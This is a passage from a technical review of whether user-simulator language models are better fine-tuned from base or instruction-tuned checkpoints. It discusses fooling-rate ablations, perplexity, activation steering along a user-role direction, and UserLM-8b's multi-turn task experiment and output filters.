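For the test, the researchers take a real conversation that the simulator has not trained on, stop it just before one of the person's messages, and have the simulator write the next message. They then show the real and simulated messages to a language model judge, which has to pick the human's. The fooling rate is the share of cases in which the judge picks the simulator's. Zhu and colleagues used about 40 stopping points for each person and averaged the results from two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

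| Model | Start | Training | Fooling rate, GPT-5.5 | Fooling rate, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Instruct | None | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Base | LoRA | 0.431 | 0.475 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Instruct | LoRA | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Instruct | Full | 0.588 | 0.546 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Instruct | None | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Base | LoRA | 0.363 | 0.450 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Instruct | LoRA | 0.467 | 0.551 |
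| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Instruct | Full | 0.650 | 0.588 |

The target is 0.5, because a judge that can't tell the two messages apart will pick the simulator's half the time. A rate of 0.65 means that the judge picked the simulator's message as the human one more often than the real person's, which can happen if the simulator exaggerates quirks that the judge associates with people. So the rates for full fine-tuning are the highest in the table but not necessarily the best.

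At 4B the two starts differ very little. At 35B the instruct start has the higher rate with both judges. With GPT-5.5 it is also clearly closer to the target, 0.033 away compared with 0.137 for the base start. With Sonnet 4.6 the base start is about 0.05 below the target and the instruct start is about 0.05 above it, so those results don't favor either start.

Even the larger gap is well within the range of chance. With $n = 80$ judgments per simulator, the standard error of the difference between two fooling rates $f_1$ and $f_2$ is approximately

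$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{f_1(1-f_1)}{n} + \frac{f_2(1-f_2)}{n}}$$

For 0.363 and 0.467, the standard error of the gap is about 0.078. The gap of 0.104 is 1.3 standard errors, and a gap at least that large would occur nearly one time in five if the two starts were equally good. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.05 higher for the base start to 0.26 lower. Both simulators were tested at the same points in the same conversations, so a paired analysis could give a somewhat different standard error, but it would require the individual judgments. Adding the second judge doesn't double the evidence, because it scored the same simulated messages.

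The main validation of the chosen simulator also shows how noisy the fooling rates are. In that validation, the 35B instruct-start model with LoRA had fooling rates of 0.540 and 0.480 with the same two volunteer judges, an average of 0.510. In the ablation, its rate was 0.467 with one judge and 0.551 with the other. Differences of that size arise even when the starting checkpoint is the same.

A larger test was possible. Detecting a true difference of 0.10 with 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level takes about 390 judgments per simulator, and the held-out sessions of these two volunteers contain 527 messages. But Zhu and colleagues wanted a workable simulator and had no particular interest in base models. They chose the 35B instruct model with LoRA because its fooling rate was near 0.5 and because training and storing a small adapter for each person takes much less compute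 and storage than a whole model. They also worried that full fine-tuning on so few messages would overfit.

The table has no base model with full fine-tuning, and the type of fine-tuning seems to matter. For instruct models, full fine-tuning gave a higher fooling rate than LoRA, by 0.163 at 4B and 0.183 at 35B with GPT-5.5 as judge, each a little over two standard errors. With Sonnet 4.6 as judge, the increases were 0.121 and 0.037. These results are weakly consistent with the idea that LoRA preserves more of the assistant's behavior. Without results for base models, we can't tell whether full fine-tuning removes something specific to assistants or would raise the fooling rate from any starting checkpoint.

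### Why the two ablations might differ

The two studies have little in common apart from the question:

| | UserLM ablation | PALATE ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Who the simulator imitates | ChatGPT users in general | One particular person |
| Who the user talks to | ChatGPT | A fictional character |
| Training data per simulator | 1,047,930 samples | 732 or 858 samples |
| Models | Llama, 1b and 8b | Qwen3.5, 4B and 35B-A3B |
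| Type of fine-tuning | Full | LoRA from both starts, full from instruct only |
| Test | Perplexity and six behavioral tests | A judge picks between a real and a simulated message |
| Size of test | 2,000 openings or questions in most tests | About 80 messages |
| Reported runs per simulator | One | One |

One study used more than a thousand times as much data as the other, and the better starting checkpoint may depend on the amount of data. A million samples are enough for a base model to learn the task format, after which it differs from an instruct model mostly in style. With 800 samples, an instruct model has an advantage because it can already follow the task instruction that precedes each sample. If this is right, the base model's advantage should grow with the amount of data, but neither study varied the amount, so this explanation is a guess.

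The type of fine-tuning is unlikely to explain the disagreement. If LoRA preserves more of the assistant's behavior than full fine-tuning does, starting from the instruct checkpoint should have hurt most in PALATE, where the main comparison uses LoRA. Instead, the clear disadvantage appears in the UserLM ablation, which uses full fine-tuning.

Differences between the tests probably explain more. PALATE's judges are general assistant models with a prompt, while Pangram is a specialized detector. Gul and colleagues argue that prompted judges measure naturalness poorly because much of what makes a user's messages natural is hard to put into instructions. They cite earlier work in which such judges were bad at telling AI text from human text. PALATE's judges rejected every message from the instruct models before fine-tuning, so they can spot an obvious assistant. But they may miss the fainter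 traces that remain after fine-tuning, which is where the two starting points would differ. A fooling rate near 0.5 therefore doesn't show that the assistant's style has gone.

PALATE also tests messages in the middle of real conversations, where the simulator can imitate the user's earlier messages, while the UserLM style tests use opening messages, where there are none to imitate. An instruct-start simulator may write convincingly after a few real messages but still sound like an assistant when it writes the first one.

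The UserLM ablation used a big test and found a large difference in style between the two starting points, which PALATE can neither confirm nor contradict. PALATE shows that, in the right setting, 800 messages and a small adapter are enough to take an instruct model from never fooling a judge to fooling it about half the time. There is no strong evidence that a developer with a small amount of data from a specific group of users should avoid starting from an instruct model.

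### Matched pairs before fine-tuning

Model family is another possible explanation, since one ablation used Llama and the other Qwen. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of seven models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, using prompting without further fine-tuning. Each model received part of a real conversation and wrote eight versions of the next user turn. The conversations came from Reddit, two chatbot datasets and two datasets of people planning or booking something together.

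Base models wrote more like people in all three families. Kang and colleagues measured this with MAUVE, which represents each text as a point in a space of meanings and scores from 0 to 1 how well the simulated texts cover the same regions as the human ones. On Reddit and the two chatbot collections, the base models scored 0.95 to 0.97, and the instruct models scored substantially lower. On Reddit, the base model in every pair also produced more varied replies. Instruction tuning therefore does make Qwen models worse at simulating users in some ways, so PALATE's weak result is probably not because Qwen is an exception.

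The results on copying match the UserLM ablation. In one task, a user with a private list of preferences plans a trip with an assistant. In one example, the assistant opens by asking how the user is doing. The real user and the base model both say they are fine and thank the assistant. The instruct model says it's good and immediately asks for places that are "COVID friendly" and have outdoor seating, both taken from its list. On average, the instruct models expressed 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 for the base models and 0.9 for people. Kang and colleagues note that these counts exaggerate the difference, because instruct models reuse the list's wording, which the model doing the counting detects more easily than a paraphrase. That reuse is still relevant, because the instruct-start UserLM kept the same habit after fine-tuning.

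The starting checkpoint affects what simulated users do in a conversation less than it affects how they word it. Kang and colleagues labeled each turn in a set of booking conversations by its function, such as giving information or making a request, and scored how far the simulated users' sequences of labels differed from those of real users, from 0 (identical) to 1. For sequences of three turns, the base and instruct versions of Mistral-Small-24B scored 0.330 and 0.346, and those of Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.325 and 0.321. Only Qwen3-14B showed a clear gap, with 0.331 for the base version and 0.389 for the version trained to reason. For single turns, the instruct version of Qwen2.5-14B was clearly closer to real users (0.119) than the base version (0.175).

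The comparison isn't perfectly even because the base models got only a plain transcript to continue, while the instruct models also got a short instruction to simulate the user. That instruction left out the advice about typos and brevity that other researchers include. A better prompt might have narrowed the gap, but probably not by much, judging by the naturalness scores of prompted models elsewhere.

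Kang and colleagues' perplexity results also conflict with those of the UserLM study. They report that instruct models assign much higher perplexity to human text than to their own, while base models assign about the same perplexity to both, and they take this as evidence that base models fit human users well. But in the UserLM study, Naous and colleagues found that base models without fine-tuning predicted users' turns on PRISM worse than prompted instruct models did, at both sizes. Part of the explanation may be that Kang and colleagues always gave the model at least one earlier turn from each speaker, while the UserLM measurements include opening messages, where a base model has very little to indicate what kind of text to continue. If so, base models can continue a conversation well as a user without fine-tuning, but need it to start one well.

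Kang and colleagues acknowledge that base models sometimes drift off topic and lose track of the user's goal in long conversations. They address this with a "tandem model", in which a base model writes several candidate messages and an instruct model picks the most suitable one, unchanged. The tandem kept nearly all of the base models' variety, and its three-turn sequences were closer to people's (0.280) than those of any single model with more than 10 billion parameters. It takes a user's way of writing from the base model and the ability to stay on task from the instruct model. A simulator needs both, and the UserLM ablation found that each type of checkpoint was better at one of them.

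### Other comparisons on the same data

A limited search found no third study that fine-tuned both the base and instruction-tuned checkpoints of the same model on the same conversations for user simulation. The closest comparison is between two simulators from different groups, UserLM-8b and SFTUser-14B. Suh and colleagues trained SFTUser-14B from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Gul and colleagues note that both simulators learned from the same WildChat collection but started from different checkpoints. UserLM-8b is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and SFTUser-14B is a Qwen model with 14 billion, so a difference between them could come from the size, the model family or the starting checkpoint. Gul and colleagues also trained a simulator from Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which is closer to UserLM-8b in size and family. But they used a newer version of WildChat and removed every conversation with only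 one user turn, which changes what the simulator learns about continuing and ending a conversation.

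## Why the starting point might matter: explanations and evidence from inside the models

In the UserLM ablation, simulators trained from a base model wrote more like people, and copied less from their intent, than simulators trained from the instruct version. The ablation wasn't designed to find out why. There are four plausible explanations, and more than one of them could be true:

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right | What a developer could do |
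|---|---|---|
| Base models start out closer to human writing | An untrained base model predicts users' turns better than its instruct version | Start from a base model |
| Assistant training narrows the range of text a model produces | The instruct-start simulator is overconfident and repetitive, and keeps improving with more training | Train for longer |
| The instruct model has an internal assistant role that survives fine-tuning | The role is still detectable after fine-tuning, and suppressing it makes the simulator more user-like | Suppress the role directly |
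| The training settings or chat template happened to suit base models | The gap closes when each start gets its own settings | Tune the settings |

### Are base models closer to users at the start?

Naous and colleagues favor the idea that base models have a head start. They note that developers typically train assistants on synthetic data, which they suspect is far from how users behave, while most of a base model's training text could be human-written. Their own perplexity measurements, taken before any training on users' turns, don't support this:

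| Model | WildChat, no intent | WildChat, with intent | PRISM, no intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1b-Base | 37.68 | 29.09 | 84.00 |
| Llama3.2-1b-Instruct | 26.08 | 16.08 | 35.02 |
| Llama3-8b-Base | 98.29 | 48.13 | 89.98 |
| Llama3-8b-Instruct | 26.19 | 21.40 | 40.25 |

Before training on users' turns, the base model has worse perplexity than the instruct version in every comparison, including on PRISM with an intent. On WildChat without an intent, the 8b base model gives each token about a quarter of the probability that the instruct version does (by geometric mean). After training on users' turns, the same base model has a perplexity of 4.33 on WildChat with an intent. On this measure, the base model starts farther from users but is easier to move toward them.

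Comparing perplexity may be unfair to the base model, though, because the test probably uses the chat format. Role markers appear throughout the instruct model's assistant training but were probably rare or absent in the base model's training data, so they give the base model little indication that the next text is a chat message rather than a news article or a piece of code.

Some of the scores suggest a format problem. Without an intent, the 8b base model's perplexity on WildChat is 2.6 times that of the 1b base model, though the larger model presumably hasn't learned less about how people write. Adding the intent, a sentence that begins "You are a user chatting with an assistant language model", halves the 8b base model's perplexity but lowers the 8b instruct model's by only 18 percent. The intent identifies the kind of text as well as the topic, which should help a model that can't recognize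 the format. At 1b, however, the intent lowers the instruct model's perplexity more than the base model's (38 percent against 23), so the evidence is mixed.

Even one unfamiliar token can raise the average loss substantially. Suppose the test also scores the marker that closes each turn, and the base model gives it a probability of one in a billion. In a 20-token message, that adds about 1.04 to the average loss. The gap between the 8b base and instruct models on WildChat without an intent is 1.32. Naous and colleagues don't say whether they scored this marker. They chose the instruct models' role-playing prompt for its low perplexity on WildChat, but they mention no similar tuning for the base models.

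Kang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by giving base models a plain transcript to continue, and the base models wrote more like people. So base models probably have a head start that is hard to see until they have learned the chat format. Training on users' turns teaches them the format, which would explain why their perplexity falls so far. Scoring base models on plain WildChat transcripts before this training would check this and take little compute, but Naous and colleagues don't report doing so.

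### Does assistant training narrow the output?

Assistant training could also make a model harder to retrain by concentrating its probability on a few ways of putting things. In a common form of preference training, the model earns a reward $r(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the earlier model $\pi_0$. The ideal result of that training is

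$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the earlier model was equally likely to produce two phrasings, their rewards differ by 0.5, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The preferred phrasing becomes $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely as the other. Even mild preferences can therefore remove most of the variety.

This narrowing applies to assistant replies, so it can explain the ablation only if it carries over to user turns, and there is some evidence that it does. Kang and colleagues cite six studies for the complaint that instruct models produce too little variety in words and meanings when they simulate users. In the ablation, simulators trained from instruct checkpoints also wrote less varied openings than those trained from base checkpoints, even after fine-tuning.

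The mathematics of fine-tuning suggests why a narrowed model might learn slowly. A model computes a raw score, or logit, $z_k$ for each possible next token $k$ and converts these scores into probabilities. If $w$ is the token that the user actually wrote, the gradient of the loss $\ell$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = P(k) - \mathbf{1}[k = w]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k = w]$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. The upward push on the correct token is $1 - P(w)$, which can't exceed 1. A model that gives this token a probability of one in a hundred gets a push of 0.99. If the probability is one in a million, the push is hardly any stronger, although the score has much further to rise. A narrowed model can still learn to write like a user, but it may need more steps. If so, an instruct-start simulator should keep improving after a base-start one has leveled off. Naous and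 colleagues don't publish the training curves that would show this.

Narrowing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The untrained instruct models predicted users' turns better than the base models did, and a severely narrowed model should have predicted them badly. Narrowing also doesn't explain why a simulator prefers certain words, such as those in its intent.

A developer could test for overconfidence without retraining. Dividing every logit by a temperature $T$ greater than 1 flattens the model's probabilities. If the instruct-start simulator is only too confident, a single well-chosen $T$ should bring its perplexity close to that of the base-start simulator. If the perplexity barely moves, the simulator has also learned to favor the wrong tokens.

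### A user direction inside an instruct model

Some researchers look for roles in a model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. They average the activations in two situations and subtract one average from the other to get a direction. They then test whether the direction affects behavior by adding it to the activations while the model writes, which they call steering.

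Jeong and colleagues used this method to find a direction that separates the user's role from the assistant's in Qwen 3.5 9B. They took 720 real conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 30 from each of 24 categories. The model wrote reflections on each conversation from the user's side and from the assistant's side, using three wordings of the instruction. Reflections from both sides cover the same conversation, so most of the effect of its topic should cancel out. GPT 5 Mini checked the reflections, and the team discarded those that didn't fit the assigned role.

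Let $h_\ell(d, \text{user})$ and $h_\ell(d, \text{asst})$ be the activations at layer $\ell$ on the first token of the two reflections on conversation $d$. For a set of conversations $\mathcal{D}$, the user role vector is

$$\mathbf{v}_\ell = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{d \in \mathcal{D}}\big(h_\ell(d,\text{user}) - h_\ell(d,\text{asst})\big)$$

To steer the model, Jeong and colleagues replace the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at each token $t$ with

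$$\tilde{h}_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t} + \alpha\,\lVert h_{\ell,t}\rVert\,\frac{\mathbf{v}_\ell}{\lVert \mathbf{v}_\ell \rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the added vector is 30 percent as long as the original activation.

They then had the model write requests for 100 task goals without telling it to act as a user. GPT 5 Mini scored each request from 1 to 5 on brevity, informality and how little information it gave away at once. Steering worked best at layers 11 to 13. At layer 11 with $\alpha = 0.3$, the average score rose from 1.51 to 3.76, while steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 1.05. Steering at these layers also beat a prompt that asked for a user-like message. Other runs with the same layer and strength scored about 3.4, so 3.76 may be a little high. Thirty people who rated 200 of the requests also scored the steered ones higher, with an average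 of 3.77 compared with 2.23 without steering.

Steering doesn't fix every problem with a simulated user. The steered request for help with flat-pack furniture is much shorter than the original, but it still includes "Could you please guide me through the process?" Copying also gets worse. Jeong and colleagues measured the share of a request's words that also appear, in the same order, in the task goal, and it rose from 0.295 at $\alpha = 0.1$ to 0.625 at $\alpha = 0.3$. Some increase is expected, because shorter requests leave less room for other words. But copying was one of the clearest problems with the instruct-start UserLM, and a stronger user role doesn't seem to fix it.

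Jeong and colleagues also compared the user role vector with directions for 20 traits that they considered typical of assistants. Most of these directions pointed away from the user vector, especially those for "accommodating", "rational" and "cooperative". The opposition was modest, and a few traits, including "patient" and "deferential", pointed slightly toward the user, so the user role isn't simply the opposite of the assistant role.

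Activation along the user direction also fell over the course of a conversation, with all four kinds of prompt the team tried. For this test, they took 100 real conversations of 20 to 40 messages, kept the assistant's replies as they were and had the model write the user's side. We would expect this decline if the model slips back toward its default role. It may matter for realism, because activation along this direction correlated with similarity to real students in 3,150 simulated tutoring conversations ($r = 0.43$, or 0.31 after controlling for length).

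Steering can keep the user role strong, but strong steering pushes every simulated user toward the same generic user. When the prompt described a particular student's writing style, similarity to that student fell from 3.49 without steering to 3.20 at $\alpha = 0.3$. When the prompt described how the student interacts, similarity rose slightly under weak steering, from 3.19 to 3.24, then fell to 2.97 under stronger steering. In tutoring conversations without a profile, strong steering made the simulated students express doubt in 57.2 percent of their messages, compared with 33.7 percent for real students.

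The main results come from one model. Two others, Granite 3.3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, responded to steering at different layers and sometimes produced meaningless or repeated words when Jeong and colleagues steered them strongly.

Jeong and colleagues studied only instruction-tuned models without further fine-tuning, and showed that such a model has a user direction that prompting doesn't fully activate. They didn't test whether an assistant role survives training on a million user turns, or compare simulators trained from base and instruction-tuned checkpoints. In the ablation, the instruct-start simulators avoided answering their own questions about as well as the base-start ones, so any assistant role that survives probably affects their style more than how often they take over the assistant's job.

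### How neutral is a base model?

Research on the assistant's side of the conversation suggests a more complicated picture than Naous and colleagues' description of base models as "neutral, general-purpose models" that developers can train toward either the user or the assistant role. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three instruct models answer 240 questions while playing each of 275 characters, and again as themselves. In all three models, the main difference between characters was similar, running from figures such as bards and ghosts to professionals such as consultants and reviewers. The default assistant sat near the professional end. They define the assistant axis as the default assistant's average activation minus the characters' average activation.

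The team found much of this structure in base models too. When the base version of Gemma 2 27B processed text written by the instruct version, the main differences between characters were nearly identical to those in the instruct version. Some similarity is expected because both versions processed the same text, but a second test is more convincing. Lu and colleagues took the assistant axis from the instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions as they completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering toward the assistant produced more therapists and consultants, more traits such as friendliness and helpfulness, and fewer people with a religious purpose.

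Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant is built mostly from helpful human characters that a base model has already learned, and that post-training adds other associations, such as being an AI. A base model is therefore neutral only in that it doesn't default to the assistant. Training it on users' turns selects one of many possible writers, whereas training an instruct model first has to move it away from the assistant default. This supports the role explanation, but it also means the two starting points differ only in degree.

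Suppressing the assistant would also not be enough to produce a realistic user. When Lu and colleagues steered the Llama and Gemma instruct models far from the assistant, the models wrote in a mystical, theatrical style. In Qwen and Llama, the characters most like a careless chatbot user, such as the teenager, the amateur and the procrastinator, stood out on a different axis from the one for closeness to the assistant.

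Base models may also have learned assistant writing directly from their pretraining data. Web text collected since ChatGPT's release in 2022 can include its answers, and developers can add examples of instructions and responses. Either would make a base model less neutral, and the problem could be worse in newer models than in the Llama 3 models used for the ablation. We don't have figures for how much assistant writing the Llama or Qwen pretraining data contains. Kang and colleagues still found the difference between base and instruction-tuned checkpoints in Qwen3-14B, a newer model, so such data evidently hasn't erased it.

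### Training settings and the chat template

The gap in the ablation could also come from training details, since Naous and colleagues report only one set of training settings for all their simulators. The chat template could also hinder instruct models, which have learned to write after the assistant marker but now have to write after the user marker.

The instruct-start simulators' high perplexities on PRISM don't show which explanation is right. USP-8b, which started from a base model, has an even higher perplexity on the same test (30.16), but its messages are much more natural than theirs. A high perplexity is therefore a poor sign of leftover assistant style. It may only mean that the test's format or the wording of its intents differs from what the simulator learned in training.

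The behavioral results are harder to explain by poor settings, which could have widened the gap but probably didn't create it. Models trained from the base checkpoint are clearly ahead on naturalness at both sizes, and Kang and colleagues found a similar difference in style without any fine-tuning.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would use a model family whose developer publishes the pretraining data and a checkpoint from each stage of training, as the research institute Ai2 does with OLMo. Researchers could fine-tune the base model, the model after instruction tuning and the model after preference training on the same user turns. A fourth starting point would be a base model trained briefly on conversations between people in the chat template, which teaches the format without the assistant's style. Researchers would tune the learning rate separately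 for each starting point, do at least three training runs from each, and test the models regularly during training.

If settings caused the gap, it should mostly disappear in this comparison. If base models have a hidden head start, the base model that has already learned the template should lead after only a few hundred samples. If narrowing is the cause, the disadvantage should appear mainly after preference training and shrink with a higher temperature or longer fine-tuning. The open pretraining data would also let the researchers test whether assistant-like text makes a difference by training a small base model without it.

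To test for a surviving assistant role, researchers would give all the finished simulators the same real conversations and compare their activations along the user and assistant directions. Using the same conversations keeps differences in the simulators' own writing from affecting the measurement. The researchers would then steer the instruct-start simulator until its activations match those of the base-start one. If its messages become more natural, the surviving role helped make them unnatural. If they don't, the difference in activations is probably harmless.

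This is practical with a small model. If each run took as long as UserLM-1b's, three runs from each of the four starting checkpoints would take about a month on the same machine, not counting the learning-rate searches and the extra pretraining.

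## What a simulator trained from a base model gets wrong in use

Most of the tests so far evaluate one message at a time. In use, a simulator has to hold a whole conversation and convey the full task to the assistant. Naous and colleagues tested UserLM-8b this way on 65 programming and math tasks. Its conversations varied more than those of prompted models, but it left out parts of the task, invented others, and needed four filters before its messages were good enough to use.

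### The conversation experiment

The tasks come from a collection that Laban, Hayashi and colleagues built for *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), a study of how assistants perform when users reveal a task gradually. They split benchmark problems into small pieces of information. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. If the user never mentions the melting, the assistant will answer three hours and fail because of the user's omission.

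Naous and colleagues gave each simulator the full problem as its intent and ran ten conversations per task, with GPT-4o as the assistant. The assistant passed if any of its attempts gave the right answer or, for programming, code that passed hidden tests. For comparison, they also had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini play the user with prompting only. OpenAI's o3 model marked which pieces of information each user message revealed, and the team checked its marking by hand on five conversations.

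| Measure | GPT-4o-mini as user | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8b as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage: share of the pieces revealed | 86.6% | 84.7% | 76.7% |
| Conversations that repeat a required piece | 31.8% | 9.4% | 54.3% |
| Conversations that skip an optional piece (programming only) | 10.9% | 14.6% | 37.7% |
| Conversations that add a demand | 9.5% | 1.1% | 43.8% |
| Turns in the shortest and longest of ten runs (average) | 3.7 to 5.7 | 4.0 to 5.4 | 2.1 to 6.7 |
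| Difference in wording between runs of a task (0 to 1) | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Assistant's score | 73.2% | 74.6% | 57.4% |

Naous and colleagues hand-sorted the demands that UserLM-8b added. Of these, 34 percent were extra test cases, such as saying that `get_closest_vowel("FULL")` should return U. Another 21 percent were naming rules, such as calling the function "rabbit", and 20 percent were restrictions on the code, such as avoiding Python's built-in min and max functions. These three categories are all about programming, but UserLM-8b also added something in 40.2 percent of its math conversations, where an invented fact can change the answer.

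### Four filters, and the faults behind them

Naous and colleagues call the filters guardrails and describe them only for UserLM-8b.

| Filter | Fault it hides | Likely effect on the results |
|---|---|---|
| The first word can't be "I", "You" or "Here" | Many messages start the same way | More varied wording |
| The model can't produce the end-of-conversation token | Probably, leaving too early | The simulator never decides when to stop |
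| Messages over 25 words or under 3 are thrown away and regenerated | Long messages give away the whole problem | A more gradual pace, and no one-word replies |
| Exact copies of the intent or of an earlier message are thrown away and regenerated | The simulator recites its instructions or repeats itself | Less copying, though near-copies still get through |

UserLM-8b was trained from a base model, but it still stated its whole request at once when its intent contained the full problem, as prompted assistants often do. The length limit filtered out such turns, so some of the gradual disclosure in its results comes from that filter.

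The ban on first words may hide role reversion as well as monotony, because assistants often begin answers with "Here". Real users commonly begin messages with "I", so banning it makes the simulator's opening words less realistic.

Naous and colleagues don't explain why they blocked the end token, but Gul and colleagues show a conversation that UserLM-8b ends before conveying all the requirements. UserLM-8b had earlier scored best of the simulators tested at ending conversations, but that test used real conversations in which a person had written the preceding user turns. Predicting when that person would stop is a different skill from continuing until its own task is finished.

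We don't know how often the filters rejected a message, apart from a remark that very short ones were rare. If they rejected one message in fifty, UserLM-8b is nearly usable without them, but if they rejected half, the results are for heavily filtered output.

The paper describes the first-word filter as setting the words' logits to 0, which lowers their probability but doesn't rule them out. Anyone reproducing the set-up would need to set the logits to minus infinity to ban the words. The sample code on Microsoft's model card needs care too, because it also blocks the end token and cuts every message off after ten tokens.

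### Realistic users or faulty ones?

Naous and colleagues consider the assistant's lower score, 57.4 percent rather than 74.6, a more realistic estimate of how GPT-4o performs with real users. A lower score is plausible, since Zhou and colleagues found that an agent did worse with people than with the most lenient simulators. But no people attempted these 65 tasks, so we can't tell from this experiment which score is closer to GPT-4o's performance with real users. Scores like these also depend on which model plays the user. Seshadri and colleagues found that changing that model shifted an agent's success rate by up to 9 points.

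Some of the lost points may come from requirements that UserLM-8b left out. Laban and colleagues guarded against this in their original study, where every conversation was guaranteed to end with enough information to solve the task. In several hundred conversations that they checked by hand, simulation errors hurt the assistant in less than 2 percent. UserLM-8b offers no such guarantee, and the results for each type of task suggest that this matters:

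| Measure | Math, GPT-4o as user | Math, UserLM-8b as user | Programming, GPT-4o as user | Programming, UserLM-8b as user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 97.1% | 76.5% | 79.1% | 76.6% |
| Conversations that add a demand | 0.5% | 40.2% | 1.1% | 45.5% |
| Assistant's score | 85% | 46% | 70% | 63% |

The overall averages imply about 20 math tasks and 45 programming tasks. Math is less than a third of the experiment, but it accounts for about 12 of the 17 points the assistant lost. It is also where UserLM-8b's coverage is much worse than GPT-4o's.

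Omissions alone could explain the whole drop in math. Let $q$ be the share of conversations in which the user leaves something out, and $m$ the average share of the problem missing from those conversations. Coverage of 76.5 percent means that $qm = 0.235$. If the assistant always fails when something is missing and otherwise solves 85 percent of problems, its score is

$$S = 0.85\,(1 - q) = 0.85\left(1 - \frac{0.235}{m}\right)$$

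If the incomplete conversations leave out half the problem on average, $S$ is 45 percent, almost exactly what Naous and colleagues observed. The calculation is rough because some omissions are harmless. Naous and colleagues count every piece of a math problem as required, but the snowball problem can be solved without knowing about Jay's sister. Still, the math result does not mainly show that GPT-4o struggles with realistic phrasing.

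The programming result is better evidence for their interpretation. UserLM-8b's coverage on these tasks is only 2.5 points below GPT-4o's, and it skips optional pieces more often, so it probably conveys the required pieces about as well. The assistant still scores 7 points lower with UserLM-8b. That gap is a little over two standard errors if we treat all the conversations as independent, but they aren't quite independent because ten share each task. Invented demands could also account for some of the gap. For example, if the simulator asks for a function to be named "rabbit" and the hidden tests call it by its original name, a correct function would fail.

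A simulator that invents a requirement can make a test invalid, because the answer key stays the same. This can happen even when the simulated user is believable, since real users also have requirements that the benchmark's designers didn't anticipate.

UserLM-8b's repetition, by contrast, looks realistic. Gul and colleagues found that real users repeat 38.8 percent of the pieces of their request within a conversation, close to UserLM-8b's 35.1 percent on the same measure. Naous and colleagues' per-task table lists math repetition rates of 3.0 percent for UserLM-8b and 44.0 percent for GPT-4o, but these are consistent with the overall figures only if the two numbers are swapped.

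The variety in wording is probably mostly real too. UserLM-8b's opening messages were already as diverse as people's in the earlier tests, and Naous and colleagues say they added the filters for the conversation experiment. The variety in pace is harder to interpret. In the original set-up, a conversation ends when the assistant gets the answer right or the user runs out of information to reveal. With the end token blocked, we can't tell from the number of turns when a user would have chosen to leave. Laban and colleagues also limited their simulated user to one new piece of information per turn. If the prompted simulators here kept that rule, it would explain why GPT-4o's math conversations almost all averaged between 5.3 and 5.4 turns.

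### What caused the faults

Naous and colleagues didn't test a simulator trained from an instruction-tuned checkpoint on these tasks, so we can't attribute the omissions, the invented demands or the need for filters to the base checkpoint. They could equally come from the model's size or its training data.

Naous and colleagues blame UserLM-8b's small size and expect a larger simulator to need less filtering. The experiment compares it with GPT-4o, which is far more capable in general. Their explanation is reasonable, but it is a guess because they haven't trained a larger simulator.

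The training data is at least as likely a cause. UserLM-8b learned from conversations that average about two user turns, and its intents were deliberately vague. In this experiment it received a complete problem with three to eight pieces of information and had to spread them over several turns. Its training never required it to work through a list. It had also learned to fill in details that a vague intent leaves out, and it does the same thing when it invents a function name, although here the details are already fixed.

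Some of these faults also appear in simulators trained from an instruction-tuned checkpoint. Gul and colleagues report that fine-tuned simulators commonly recite the intent, repeat earlier messages and switch into the assistant's role partway through a message. They started their own simulator from an instruction-tuned checkpoint and still penalized all three errors in its later training. So a simulator with this kind of start still needs something like the fourth filter, though perhaps less often.

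Naous and colleagues have already trained an 8b simulator from the instruct checkpoint. To make the missing comparison, they would only need to run it through the same 650 conversations, with and without the filters, and count the rejected messages.

### How well a base start can be steered

A simulator trained from a base model might be hard to steer because it skipped instruction tuning, which teaches a model to do what its prompt specifies. Training the simulator on intents seems to make up for much of the missing tuning when the goals are simple.

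Naous and colleagues trained some simulators without intents, so their opening message depended only on the header that marks a user turn. Adding an intent at test time helped these simulators less than it helped those trained with intents. An intent halves UserLM-8b's perplexity on PRISM, and lowers it by 41 percent for USP-8b, a base-start simulator trained on user profiles instead of intents.

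A base model can therefore learn to use a short description of a goal without instruction tuning. But perplexity is an easy test of steerability. Knowing that the user wants to lose weight makes the word "sugar" more predictable, so a simulator can lower its perplexity without being able to convey every item in a detailed request.

Detailed goals remain hard for these simulators. In Gul's tests, UserLM-8b's coverage fell from 88 to 47 percent as the number of items in the goal rose from one to seven. Simulators that don't start from a base model also have this problem. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) describes a simulator that was supposed to try Monday, then Tuesday, then Wednesday, but skipped to Friday when Monday failed. The paper proposes a prompt that makes the simulator keep track of what it has tried, which suggests that prompted models have the same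 weakness as fine-tuned ones.

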